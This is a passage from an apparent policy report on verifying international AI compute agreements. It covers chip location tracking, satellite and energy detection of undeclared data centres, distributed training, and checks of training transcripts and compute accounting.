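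The software can't switch a chip off, and at first nobody had to use it. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it. Nvidia later began using its commercial power to get companies to use the software. Cloud companies in South-East Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which gives them preferred access to its chips.

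In an announcement of 30 November 2026, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips. These companies could then show BIS auditors which chips they had and where. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is equal to about 0.5% of the AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025.

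Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) points out that Nvidia hasn't announced when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The requirement applies only to companies that rent out computing power, so a buyer that claims to want servers for its own use may escape it.

The requirement could still help, because Nvidia knows from its sales records how many chips a direct customer should have. If a company bought 10,000 and only 7,000 report in, it has to explain the other 3,000. A count of installed chips proves little without that comparison. Jensen Huang said of Megaspeed's deployments that Nvidia had "counted every one", but such a count can't include chips that Megaspeed never installed.

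The customer also controls the server on which the software runs, so a dishonest customer might try to falsify its reports. Cryptographic attestation makes this harder. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that the tool supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chip generations, but includes cryptographic attestation only for the two newer ones. The H100 and H200 are Hopper chips, so attestation does not cover many of the chips that smugglers have already moved, even though the H100 demonstration indicates that this hardware can send a signed, timed reply.

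Even for newer chips, attestation confirms that the component is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration, but not its location. Nvidia hasn't specified how auditors will establish location. A Chinese customer could also remotely rent a chip that is in its declared location.

### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the requirements in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking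 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Foster supports the bill, so his recollection of a private conversation isn't strong evidence. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence because it already collects location data from data centres. By May 2025, Nvidia had also acknowledged that a system reporting limited location information would be technically feasible.

The two sides may also mean different things by "feasible". Estimating which country a cooperative customer's chips are in is clearly possible, but nobody has publicly shown that the same system works reliably when a state is trying to deceive it. The industry therefore has a stronger case for requesting evidence about security than for doubting that chips can report a location at all.

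Location checks that required a new chip design would take years to introduce, but Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, expects them to need only a modest firmware update. By one IAPS estimate, a rollout could take as little as six months. If the update proved insecure and the chips needed new hardware, even the one-year deadline would be too short.

In July 2025, industry groups including SIA asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it passed any requirement. The June 2026 text largely meets that request. Commerce would have to consult industry and report to Congress within 210 days, and could then require only mechanisms consistent with its own recommendations.

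### New weaknesses and the backdoor dispute

Some critics compare location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal for an encryption device with built-in access for investigators. In 1994, the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the access feature and still use the encryption. The episode is a standard warning that a mechanism added for the authorities can be unpopular and easy to get around.

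The comparison is only partly fair. The Clipper Chip would have let investigators read private messages, whereas a landmark receives only a signature and a time. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the method would not reveal what a customer was doing with the chip or exactly where it was. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how heavily each chip is used, so this defence doesn't fully apply to it.

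Location checks still carry security risks. Firmware that answers outside messages gives attackers another place to look for flaws, and a single flaw could affect every data centre that installed the update. A central record of all chip locations would also be valuable to thieves and foreign militaries. Designers could limit the first risk by restricting the firmware to short messages in a fixed format and letting outsiders examine the code. Huizenga's text would require the later studies to assess whether each mechanism creates new vulnerabilities and how much it would cost to defeat on a large scale.

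China's objection is about control as well as security. In July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Transformer reports that the American tracking bill appeared to have added to the Chinese authorities' concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches and shouldn't have any. Timed location checks don't require backdoors or kill switches, so Nvidia's statement and the case for location verification could both be right.

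The distinction may not reassure foreign buyers much, since they have to trust that an American company won't add more controls in a later update. If Huawei eventually made enough chips for them to switch, location checks would cover a shrinking share of the world's chips. Washington could offer buyers something in return. Under Huizenga's text, Commerce would consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. A Malaysian company might accept tracking if that made it easier to get a licence.

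That offer would be more convincing if Washington committed to tracking alone. Foster has told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027, requiring an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect. This would catch some diverted chips that simple location checks miss, but it would also give the United States the power over foreign data centres that China's regulator says it fears.

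## Finding data centres nobody has declared

Location checks can't find a data centre that nobody has declared. A government that suspects a rival of running one has to look from outside, using what arms control specialists call national technical means, such as satellites and intercepted communications. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists five methods that don't need the suspected country's permission: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that if these methods fail, inspectors monitor only the compute that governments choose to show them.

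### Buildings, cooling and heat

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory in satellite images: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

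How well this works depends on the size of the site. *How to Catch a GPU* compares three sizes:

- A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW. It fits into a building of some 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside a small building looks odd.
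- A site with 1,000 draws about 1 MW and can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket.
- A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for a limit of about 10 MW comes from one experiment. The researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and more analysts. But the limit applies only to sites that nobody has tried to hide, so agencies may do worse when a site is concealed.

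False alarms are a problem even when a classifier is accurate. Suppose it wrongly flags one ordinary building in 1,000. In a province with 500,000 large buildings, it would wrongly flag 500, and analysts would have to examine each one to find a single secret site.

Infrared images measure heat directly. Wasil and colleagues consider them particularly promising because operators have trouble masking the heat of so many processors. But steelworks, chemical plants and power stations also give off a lot of heat, so a warm building is only a possible data centre. Heat is more useful for telling whether a known data centre is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this, but a foreign government would need access to the airspace to do the same.

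### From cooling fans to a chip count

Epoch AI has published the most detailed method for estimating what is inside a data centre from outside. Its researchers usually learn of a site from news reports, company statements or other databases. After reading that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and found a large area of cleared land with buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. For a secret project, they would have no such information to start from.

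Once they have the location, they count the cooling units and measure the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products converts these measurements into cooling capacity. The rest is arithmetic:

- power for computing hardware = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- number of chips = power for computing hardware ÷ (rated power per chip × 1.74)

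The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The factor of 1.74, which Epoch AI uses for many kinds of server, covers the memory, ordinary processors and network equipment around each chip. A site with 100 MW of computing hardware and chips rated at 1,000 watts would therefore hold about 57,000 chips.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the building states how much water the towers can circulate, which corresponds to about 212 MW by standard conversions.

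Most estimates are less exact. Going by manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts. When Epoch AI could check its predictions against another figure, such as a known number of chips, they fell between 77% and 118% of that figure. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although a single one can house tens of thousands of chips.

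Permits help to catch such errors. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application often lists their number and capacity. For OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six sources, whose estimates of each building's power ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Few other countries publish as many documents, and a government that was hiding a site would be unlikely to publish its permits.

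Estimates of chips are less reliable than estimates of power, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,190 watts each. It projects 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028, or about 440 watts each. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong generation of chip could therefore misjudge computing capacity by a factor of nearly three. Epoch AI infers the generation from what the owner has recently bought, which isn't possible if the owner is unknown.

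As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data centre database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The database lists 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW for computing hardware. Most of the compute it misses is probably not secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on large American sites that opened in 2024 or later. Epoch AI says that many sites below 100 MW are missing and could add up to a lot of compute.

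These estimates have had little independent testing. SemiAnalysis, which also uses satellite images, sells its model instead of publishing it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis disagree even about famous sites. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle as the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth.

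### Electricity, purchases and payments

AI data centres use roughly the same amount of electricity day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility can easily see a continuous 10 MW load in its records, but many customers besides AI data centres have one. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories run around the clock, and American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate that the world also had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. At 1 MW, similar customers also include large hospitals and cold stores, and at 100 kW there are millions of them.

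National electricity statistics are far too coarse to reveal an undeclared data centre. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 GW at about 2.5% of China's average generation, so a site drawing 40 MW would account for about 0.003%. A foreign government needs records of individual grid connections, which it can get only from a cooperative utility or by spying. Even those records leave out sites that generate their own power, as a growing number of lawful data centres do.

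Customs and procurement records reveal purchases as small as a single server, but often not where the hardware ends up. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) identified more than 750 exaflops of projected computing capacity in China, well above official targets. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, it equals the capacity of about 750,000 H100s. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, so it has an interest in alarming totals, and projected capacity includes data centres that may never open.

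A sudden rise in chip imports beyond what a country's declared sites need would be a warning sign, according to Wasil and colleagues. But the chips may be in a warehouse or on their way to another country, and chips made domestically don't appear in customs records. Banks could also report unusual payments for AI hardware. At the H100's release price, 10,000 chips cost $340 million, which is hard to pay without a bank noticing. Such a payment proves little by itself, because lawful start-ups also make large, sudden purchases.

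### Insiders and intelligence services

A whistleblower can reveal a site of any size, but larger projects have more potential whistleblowers. If each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is:

- 20 people: 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%
- 200 people: 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

Real projects choose their staff for loyalty and watch them, so 1% may be much too high. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Rewards can help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, and three people who reported Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. But rewards also attract false reports, and a government can stop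 its employees from contacting foreigners. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular interviews with staff, which require that government's agreement.

Intelligence services can intercept messages or recruit people inside a project. Internet traffic from the site is a weak clue, because the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the building during ordinary training. Sensors for vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions have to be close to the site, so according to *How to Catch a GPU* they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. They are most valuable for underground sites, which don't show up well in satellite images.

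Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. During the Cold War, by contrast, the superpowers checked some treaties with just satellites and presumably spies, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that human sources will become even more important because AI will fill electronic channels with noise and disinformation.

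### How weak signals combine

None of these signs proves much alone, so analysts combine them. Suppose they have a list of 1,000 large industrial buildings and believe that one is a secret AI data centre. The odds for any one building are then about 1 to 1,000. They find a building with three signs:

- heavy cooling equipment, which is 50 times as common at AI data centres as at the other buildings
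- a constant electrical load, which is 10 times as common
- a large recent purchase of servers, which is 5 times as common

If the signs are independent, the analysts can multiply the ratios. The odds become 50 × 10 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 71%.

But factories with heavy cooling often run day and night. Among buildings with the cooling equipment, a constant load might be only twice as common at AI data centres as at the others. The odds are then 50 × 2 × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5 to 1, or 33%. Analysts who ignored the overlap would be more than twice as confident as they should be, and might accuse a rival government of hiding a data centre when the building is a chemical plant.

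### The chance of finding a secret project

A similar mistake can make secret projects look easier to catch than they are. Suppose that satellites, electricity records, purchases and insiders each have a 30% chance of exposing a project in a given year. If the four are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^4, or 76%. Over three years, that probability rises to 99%.

Now suppose that half of all projects are careless, so each source has a 55% chance per year of detecting one, and half are careful, so each source has only a 5% chance. The average chance per source is still 30%, but the overall chance of detection is 57% after one year and 73% after three. For a careful project, it is 19% after one year and 46% after three. Governments worry most about careful, well-funded projects, so even the 73% average is too reassuring.

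Most published estimates cover chips rather than projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, for an agreement between the United States and China. The forecasters estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. They assume that most chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and that the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead inspectors to the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare.

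These figures assume that both governments want the search to succeed and make their companies help. Epoch AI's 46% is closer to what outsiders have achieved without such help, though Epoch wasn't searching for every site. Even a search that finds 98.5% of chips could miss the project that matters. Roughly 20 million AI chips had shipped by late 2025, so the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. If they were all H100s, they could carry out ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each taking about 100 days.

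### How small a site can be and still matter

The smallest site that matters depends on how much training an agreement allows. Proposals for international agreements would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. With the assumptions of the worked example at the start of the report, a run of 100 days at each limit would need:

| Limit on training compute | H100s needed | Power for hardware |
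|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 290,000 | 290 MW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 0.3 MW |

Satellites should usually reveal a site large enough for either of the top two rows of the table, if nobody is disguising it, but probably not one only large enough for the bottom two. A slower run lowers every figure in the table, and so do newer chips, which need less power for the same work.

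A ban on runs above 10^27 FLOP might therefore rely largely on satellites and other national technical means, but a ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP can't. The stricter limit comes from the proposed agreement on artificial superintelligence discussed earlier, which would require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Its supporters rely on tracing the chips, since they don't expect anyone to find clusters of that size from space.

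### Training spread over many sites

A developer can also divide one training run among several sites. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different batches of text and average their updates after every step. Each update contains about as many numbers as the model has parameters, so the connection between two groups has to carry:

bandwidth ≈ size of an update ÷ (steps between exchanges × time per step)

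For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, an update is 200 gigabytes. If each step takes 10 seconds and the groups exchange updates after every step, they need 160 gigabits per second. Exchanging updates every 100 steps reduces this to 1.6 gigabits per second. Google researchers developed DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), a well-known family of methods that exchange updates less often. Developers can also compress the updates before sending them.

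The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the average of many different copies is worse than one model trained in one place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulation based on published experiments to estimate these losses. Less frequent exchanges waste about 2% to 10% of the compute, and compression wastes about 1%. Averaging many copies usually wastes much more, from 10% to 85%.

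In the simulation, a run of 10^25 FLOP over ordinary internet connections costs about three times as much as the same run in one data centre. Larger runs are much less efficient if each site has to stay very small. The hardware costs about $31 million for 10^25 FLOP but $3.8 billion for 10^26 FLOP. The larger run produces a model about as good as one trained efficiently in one place with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, partly because small sites lack the memory for a model of the right size.

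Publicly known training runs of this kind have been much smaller. The most recent run Rahman used to test the simulation trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Its developers compressed updates 146-fold with little loss of quality, and the chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. At a commonly used ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, training a model of that size takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of 10^26. The results for larger runs are therefore extrapolations. Rahman thinks they generally understate how well the method would work, so the real losses could be smaller.

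The losses also shrink when the sites are large. Rahman cites a study that found it technically feasible to use 4,800 km of fibre to link 23 large data centres that draw 10 GW in total. Power shortages give companies a lawful reason to link sites, so inspectors can't treat a fast link between data centres as evidence of a violation.

Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers wrote the superintelligence agreement. The draft agreement already banned unregistered distributed training but did little to help inspectors detect it. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. By its estimate, this would nearly double the cost of a secret training run and require five times as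 many sites.

MIRI thinks such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of small sites, any of them could report the project, and inspecting one site might lead inspectors to the others. So spreading out the chips makes the project harder to find by satellite but easier to find through insiders. The argument is weaker for a network of a few dozen medium-sized sites with trusted staff. Scher and Thiergart worry about collections of sites with around 5,000 chips each, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

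### When better algorithms lower the requirement

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k each year, then after t years it is:

compute needed = original compute ÷ k^t

The table starts from a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today and gives the number of H100s needed to reach it in a 100-day run.

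| Years from now | Compute, k = 3 | H100s, k = 3 | Compute, k = 6 | H100s, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,700 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 |

The required site shrinks below 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that satellites can detect, after about a year if k = 3 and after seven months if k = 6. A limit fixed at 10^26 FLOP would also allow more capable models each year. After two years, a developer staying just below it could build a model that would take 9 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods if k = 3, or 3.6 × 10^27 if k = 6. The limit would therefore miss a growing number of models with the capability it was meant to catch, while also covering a growing number of ordinary products.

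Better algorithms also offset the inefficiency of distributed training. At k = 3, one year of progress makes up for the threefold loss of efficiency from spreading a training run of 10^25 FLOP over the internet.

The value of k is disputed, partly because it depends on what one measures. A model's accuracy in predicting text may improve at a different rate from its ability to write software or plan an experiment. Some gains come from extra training after the main run, or from letting a model work longer on each answer, which shifts compute use from training to inference. Epoch AI's figures for the world's capacity to run AI agents, cited at the start of the report, imply that capacity grew about 1.8 times as fast as raw compute in a year. But that measures how efficiently models run, and is weak evidence of how much compute developers need to train them.

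A secret project might also benefit less than the industry as a whole. Some new methods work well only in very large training runs, and companies keep many of their best ones private, though a state-run project could steal them. So k might be closer to 3 for a small hidden site, even if the leading companies achieve 6. Over three years, that would mean a site of 1,100 H100s if k is 3, or 130 if k is 6, but both are too small for satellites to find reliably.

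How much a small secret project matters depends on what governments fear. If they mainly want to stop a rival from getting ahead, it is less worrying, because declared projects benefit from the same algorithmic improvements and have far more chips. Rodriguez and Cox report the AI Futures Project's view that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep up. If governments want to prevent a particular capability, such as help with designing biological weapons, a secret project is still worrying even when it is years behind the leaders.

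### Searching for sites or tracking chips

Very large undeclared sites are hard to hide. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs massive chillers, a lot of power and billions of dollars, so several kinds of evidence could expose it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the chillers as key to finding such sites. However, *How to Catch a GPU* doesn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state works hard to conceal them, though it describes this range as very uncertain.

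Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should focus on tracking chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. A register of chips is useful no matter how the owner divides them among buildings. If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden sites only once, when an agreement began.

That first search would still be difficult. Using Epoch AI's data, *How to Catch a GPU* counts 20.2 million AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It estimates that governments could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, though a very high one. It is also within Epoch AI's range for the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

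Inspectors could also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. A company could report its total number of chips honestly but leave a small site off its list, either by choice or because a government ordered it to. To catch this, inspectors would have to compare the company's purchases with the chips they had counted at its declared sites, as Nvidia can do for its direct customers. They could do the same for Huawei's chips only if China opened its factories' production records.

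## Checking what a known data centre is used for

Inspectors who have found a data centre and counted its chips still don't know whether the chips were used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. They could find out by reading everything stored at the site, but no company or government would let a rival copy its model weights, training data and customers' messages. Inspectors therefore need methods that reveal whether the operator broke a rule and very little else.

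Baker and colleagues separate an operator's claim that it ran certain jobs from its claim that it ran nothing else. Inspectors can check the first claim by testing the records of those jobs, and the second by checking whether the jobs explain all of the site's computing capacity. Both checks are needed because an operator could keep accurate records of a permitted training run while hiding a forbidden one on other servers, or could invent jobs to account for the site's full capacity.

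### Saved weights and training transcripts

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check training records. While a model trains, its weights are in the chips' high-bandwidth memory, usually with a different part on each chip. Firmware would pause each chip at random moments and save a copy of the part it holds. The moments would be random so that the operator couldn't load harmless weights just before each one. The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number. The operator would keep the copy, and the chip would store the hash where the operator can't change it.

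The operator also keeps a training transcript for every run. It contains the settings and random seed, the training data in the order used, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights at regular intervals. Training is nearly deterministic, so the weights from an inspected chip should fit one of these transcripts. An operator who can't produce a matching transcript has probably hidden a run.

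Repeating a whole run to test its transcript would cost as much as the original. Shavit borrows a cheaper test from "proof of learning", a method that other researchers designed for proving who trained a model:

1. The inspectors choose two neighbouring checkpoints at random.
2. They load the earlier one and train it on the recorded data for the recorded number of steps.
3. They measure the distance between the resulting weights and the later checkpoint, and accept the segment if it is below a small tolerance.

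The tolerance is necessary because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, and the differences build up with every step.

Suppose an operator divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 segments and falsifies 5% of them. If false segments always fail the test, recomputing 60 random segments gives a 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95% chance of catching at least one. Those 60 account for 0.6% of the run's compute, so about 170 H100s could repeat them in 100 days. Each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes, so 10,000 of them would fill at least 10,000 terabytes. Longer segments would need fewer checkpoints but more recomputation.

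### How many chips to inspect

A large run leaves traces on thousands of chips, so inspectors need to examine only a few. Take a site with 100,000 H100s, a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a forbidden run lasting 100 days. Shavit assumes that the operator gets 100% of the chips' maximum speed, which is unrealistic but cautious, because it minimises the number of chips that carry evidence. With an average of one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, the sum is:

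- chips in the forbidden run: 10^26 FLOP ÷ (10^15 FLOP/s × 100 days) ≈ 11,600, or 11.6% of the site
- chance that one of these chips saved a snapshot in a given month: 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%
- chance that a randomly chosen chip carries evidence: 11.6% × 95% ≈ 11%
- chips to inspect for a 90% chance of finding evidence: log(0.1) ÷ log(0.89) ≈ 20

Over 100 days, that is about six chips a month. Training more slowly hardly helps the operator. A year-long run needs under a third as many chips, but inspectors have longer to find one of them and still need to check only about six a month. A snapshot from early in the run doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped before reaching the limit, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach twice the limit.

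Catching smaller training runs takes far more inspections. For an operator with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that it would take 60 inspections a year to catch a run slightly larger than 10^26 FLOP, but 24,300 to catch one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Worldwide, he estimates that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million fast chips would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. For the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025, the same arithmetic would give about 460 inspectors if those chips were as fast on average as he assumed.

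Each inspection covers the chip's serial number, its log and any signs of tampering. Someone with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its security, but doing so usually leaves physical damage.

The full system exists only as a design. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. It is also hard to determine through firmware which region of memory holds the weights, and whether a chip is training a model or simulating the climate. Until someone solves this problem, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator lets inspectors monitor.

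### Faked transcripts

A dishonest operator knows the real history of its model and may be willing to use more compute on a forgery than it used for training. It might present pieces of different runs as a single run, or report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Recomputing a few random segments would rarely expose the first kind of forgery, because the false join is only one point among thousands.

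Proof of training data is an attempt to close these gaps. Baker and colleagues summarise three tests that Choi and others developed in 2023:

- The starting weights have to come from an agreed random number generator, so the operator can't secretly begin with a model that it has already trained.
- The order of the training data also has to be verifiably random, so the operator can't arrange the data to steer the model towards chosen weights.
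- A model remembers the data it saw most recently unusually well, so each checkpoint should do best on the batches recorded just before it.

The memory test is cheap enough to run on every segment, which gives inspectors a chance of finding a false join.

Operators could also cheat by writing a program that appears to train a model but instead copies in finished weights disguised as training data. Inspectors could require the code to have the normal structure of training, in which the program measures the model's error, calculates how each weight contributed to it and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

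Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and nobody has proved that they would stop a new kind of forgery. Inspectors have an advantage because the operator has to commit to a transcript before it knows which tests they will use. The inspectors could therefore keep some tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

### Recomputing without copying secrets

To recompute a segment, someone has to load the real weights and data into a computer. Shavit proposes using a small "trusted cluster" with no outside connection. The operator first hands over only hashes of its transcript, then later brings the files into the cluster, where inspectors can confirm that they match the hashes.

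Rival governments could each guard against the other during an inspection. In the arrangement Baker and colleagues describe, the inspectors supply and secure the chips, so they know the tests run properly. The operator controls the surrounding room, searches people as they leave and monitors every outgoing message. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", has to leave the room.

Reporting only pass-or-fail results severely limits how much can leak. A model with one trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each contains 8 trillion bits, while 1,000 pass-or-fail results contain only 1,000. Still, a well-chosen test could reveal something valuable, such as whether the operator uses a particular training method. The two sides would have to agree on which kinds of tests are allowed, without the operator learning the exact tests in advance.

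Hidden hardware features are a harder problem. To repeat a run accurately, inspectors may need the same kind of chip as the operator, perhaps one designed in the operator's country. A concealed circuit could make that chip give false results. Inspectors could convert the program to run on another supplier's chips and check whether the results are similar. Simulating the suspect chip in software would be more exact, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that it would cost about 10,000 times as much as using the chip.

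### Recomputing inference and reinforcement learning

Inference leaves no series of checkpoints to test, so inspectors would need a sample of recorded questions and answers. A language model normally chooses each token at random from a list of likely ones, so repeating a question can produce a different answer. But computers make this choice using a random seed, and with the same seed they should make the same choice again.

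*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes such a test. The inspector regenerates each token with the same model, settings and recorded seed as the operator, then counts the mismatches. Small rounding differences can occasionally change a token, so the inspector has to tolerate a few mismatches. The test can take fairly little compute, because the model can process the whole recorded answer in one pass instead of producing it again token by token.

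Matching answers show that a particular model could have produced them, but not how much computing the operator did. The operator might have reused stored answers for many identical questions, or designed questions whose answers are easy to predict, and then claimed the full compute for each one. Inspectors can look for duplicates and require the model's intermediate calculations to match as well as its answers. They also need access to stored customer messages, which raises privacy concerns even if only a trusted cluster processes them.

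Inference already uses most AI compute, so these difficulties affect a large part of what a site declares. Reinforcement learning makes the division between training and inference less clear. In this kind of training, a model produces many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts can take most of the compute, and it looks like ordinary inference.

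An operator using reinforcement learning could declare the generation of answers as serving customers and report only the weight updates as training. Recomputing the answers wouldn't expose this, because the answers would be genuine. Inspectors would have to find out where the answers went. Reinforcement learning also weakens the tests on training transcripts, since the model generates its own data as it learns and the operator can't commit to the data or their order in advance. Neither Shavit nor Baker and colleagues has a complete solution to this.

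### Compute accounting

Inspectors use compute accounting to check for undeclared work. They measure how much computing a site could have done, subtract what its declared jobs needed, and ask what happened to the rest.

They can measure both sides of this account in several ways. The simplest is to count the hours that the chips were active and estimate how many of them the declared jobs needed:

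chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (chip's maximum operations per hour × share of maximum speed achieved)

Most of the difficulty comes from estimating how close to their maximum speed the chips run, which can be anywhere from below 1% to about 90% depending on the job and the quality of the code. An operator whose code is better than the inspectors think will finish its declared work early, leaving time for undeclared work.

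Inspectors can also estimate how many operations the chips have performed by measuring their energy use and multiplying it by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. But that ratio varies with temperature, clock speed and the type of calculation. Developers also often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a chip may perform more operations than the job requires. Wasil and colleagues think measuring a site's total energy use may reveal only large violations. Inspectors could instead compare each job's detailed pattern of power use with the pattern they expect, though an operator might be able to imitate the expected pattern.

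An example shows how much these errors matter. Over 100 days, a site with 100,000 H100s has 10 million chip-days available, and the operator's declarations account for all of them.

| Declared use | Chip-days | Possible error | Hidden chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% of maximum speed | 5.8 million | The code actually reached 44% | 0.5 million |
| Inference | 3.2 million | The operator invented a tenth of it | 0.3 million |
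| Idle or under repair | 1.0 million | A tenth of these chips were working | 0.1 million |
| Total | 10.0 million | | 0.9 million |

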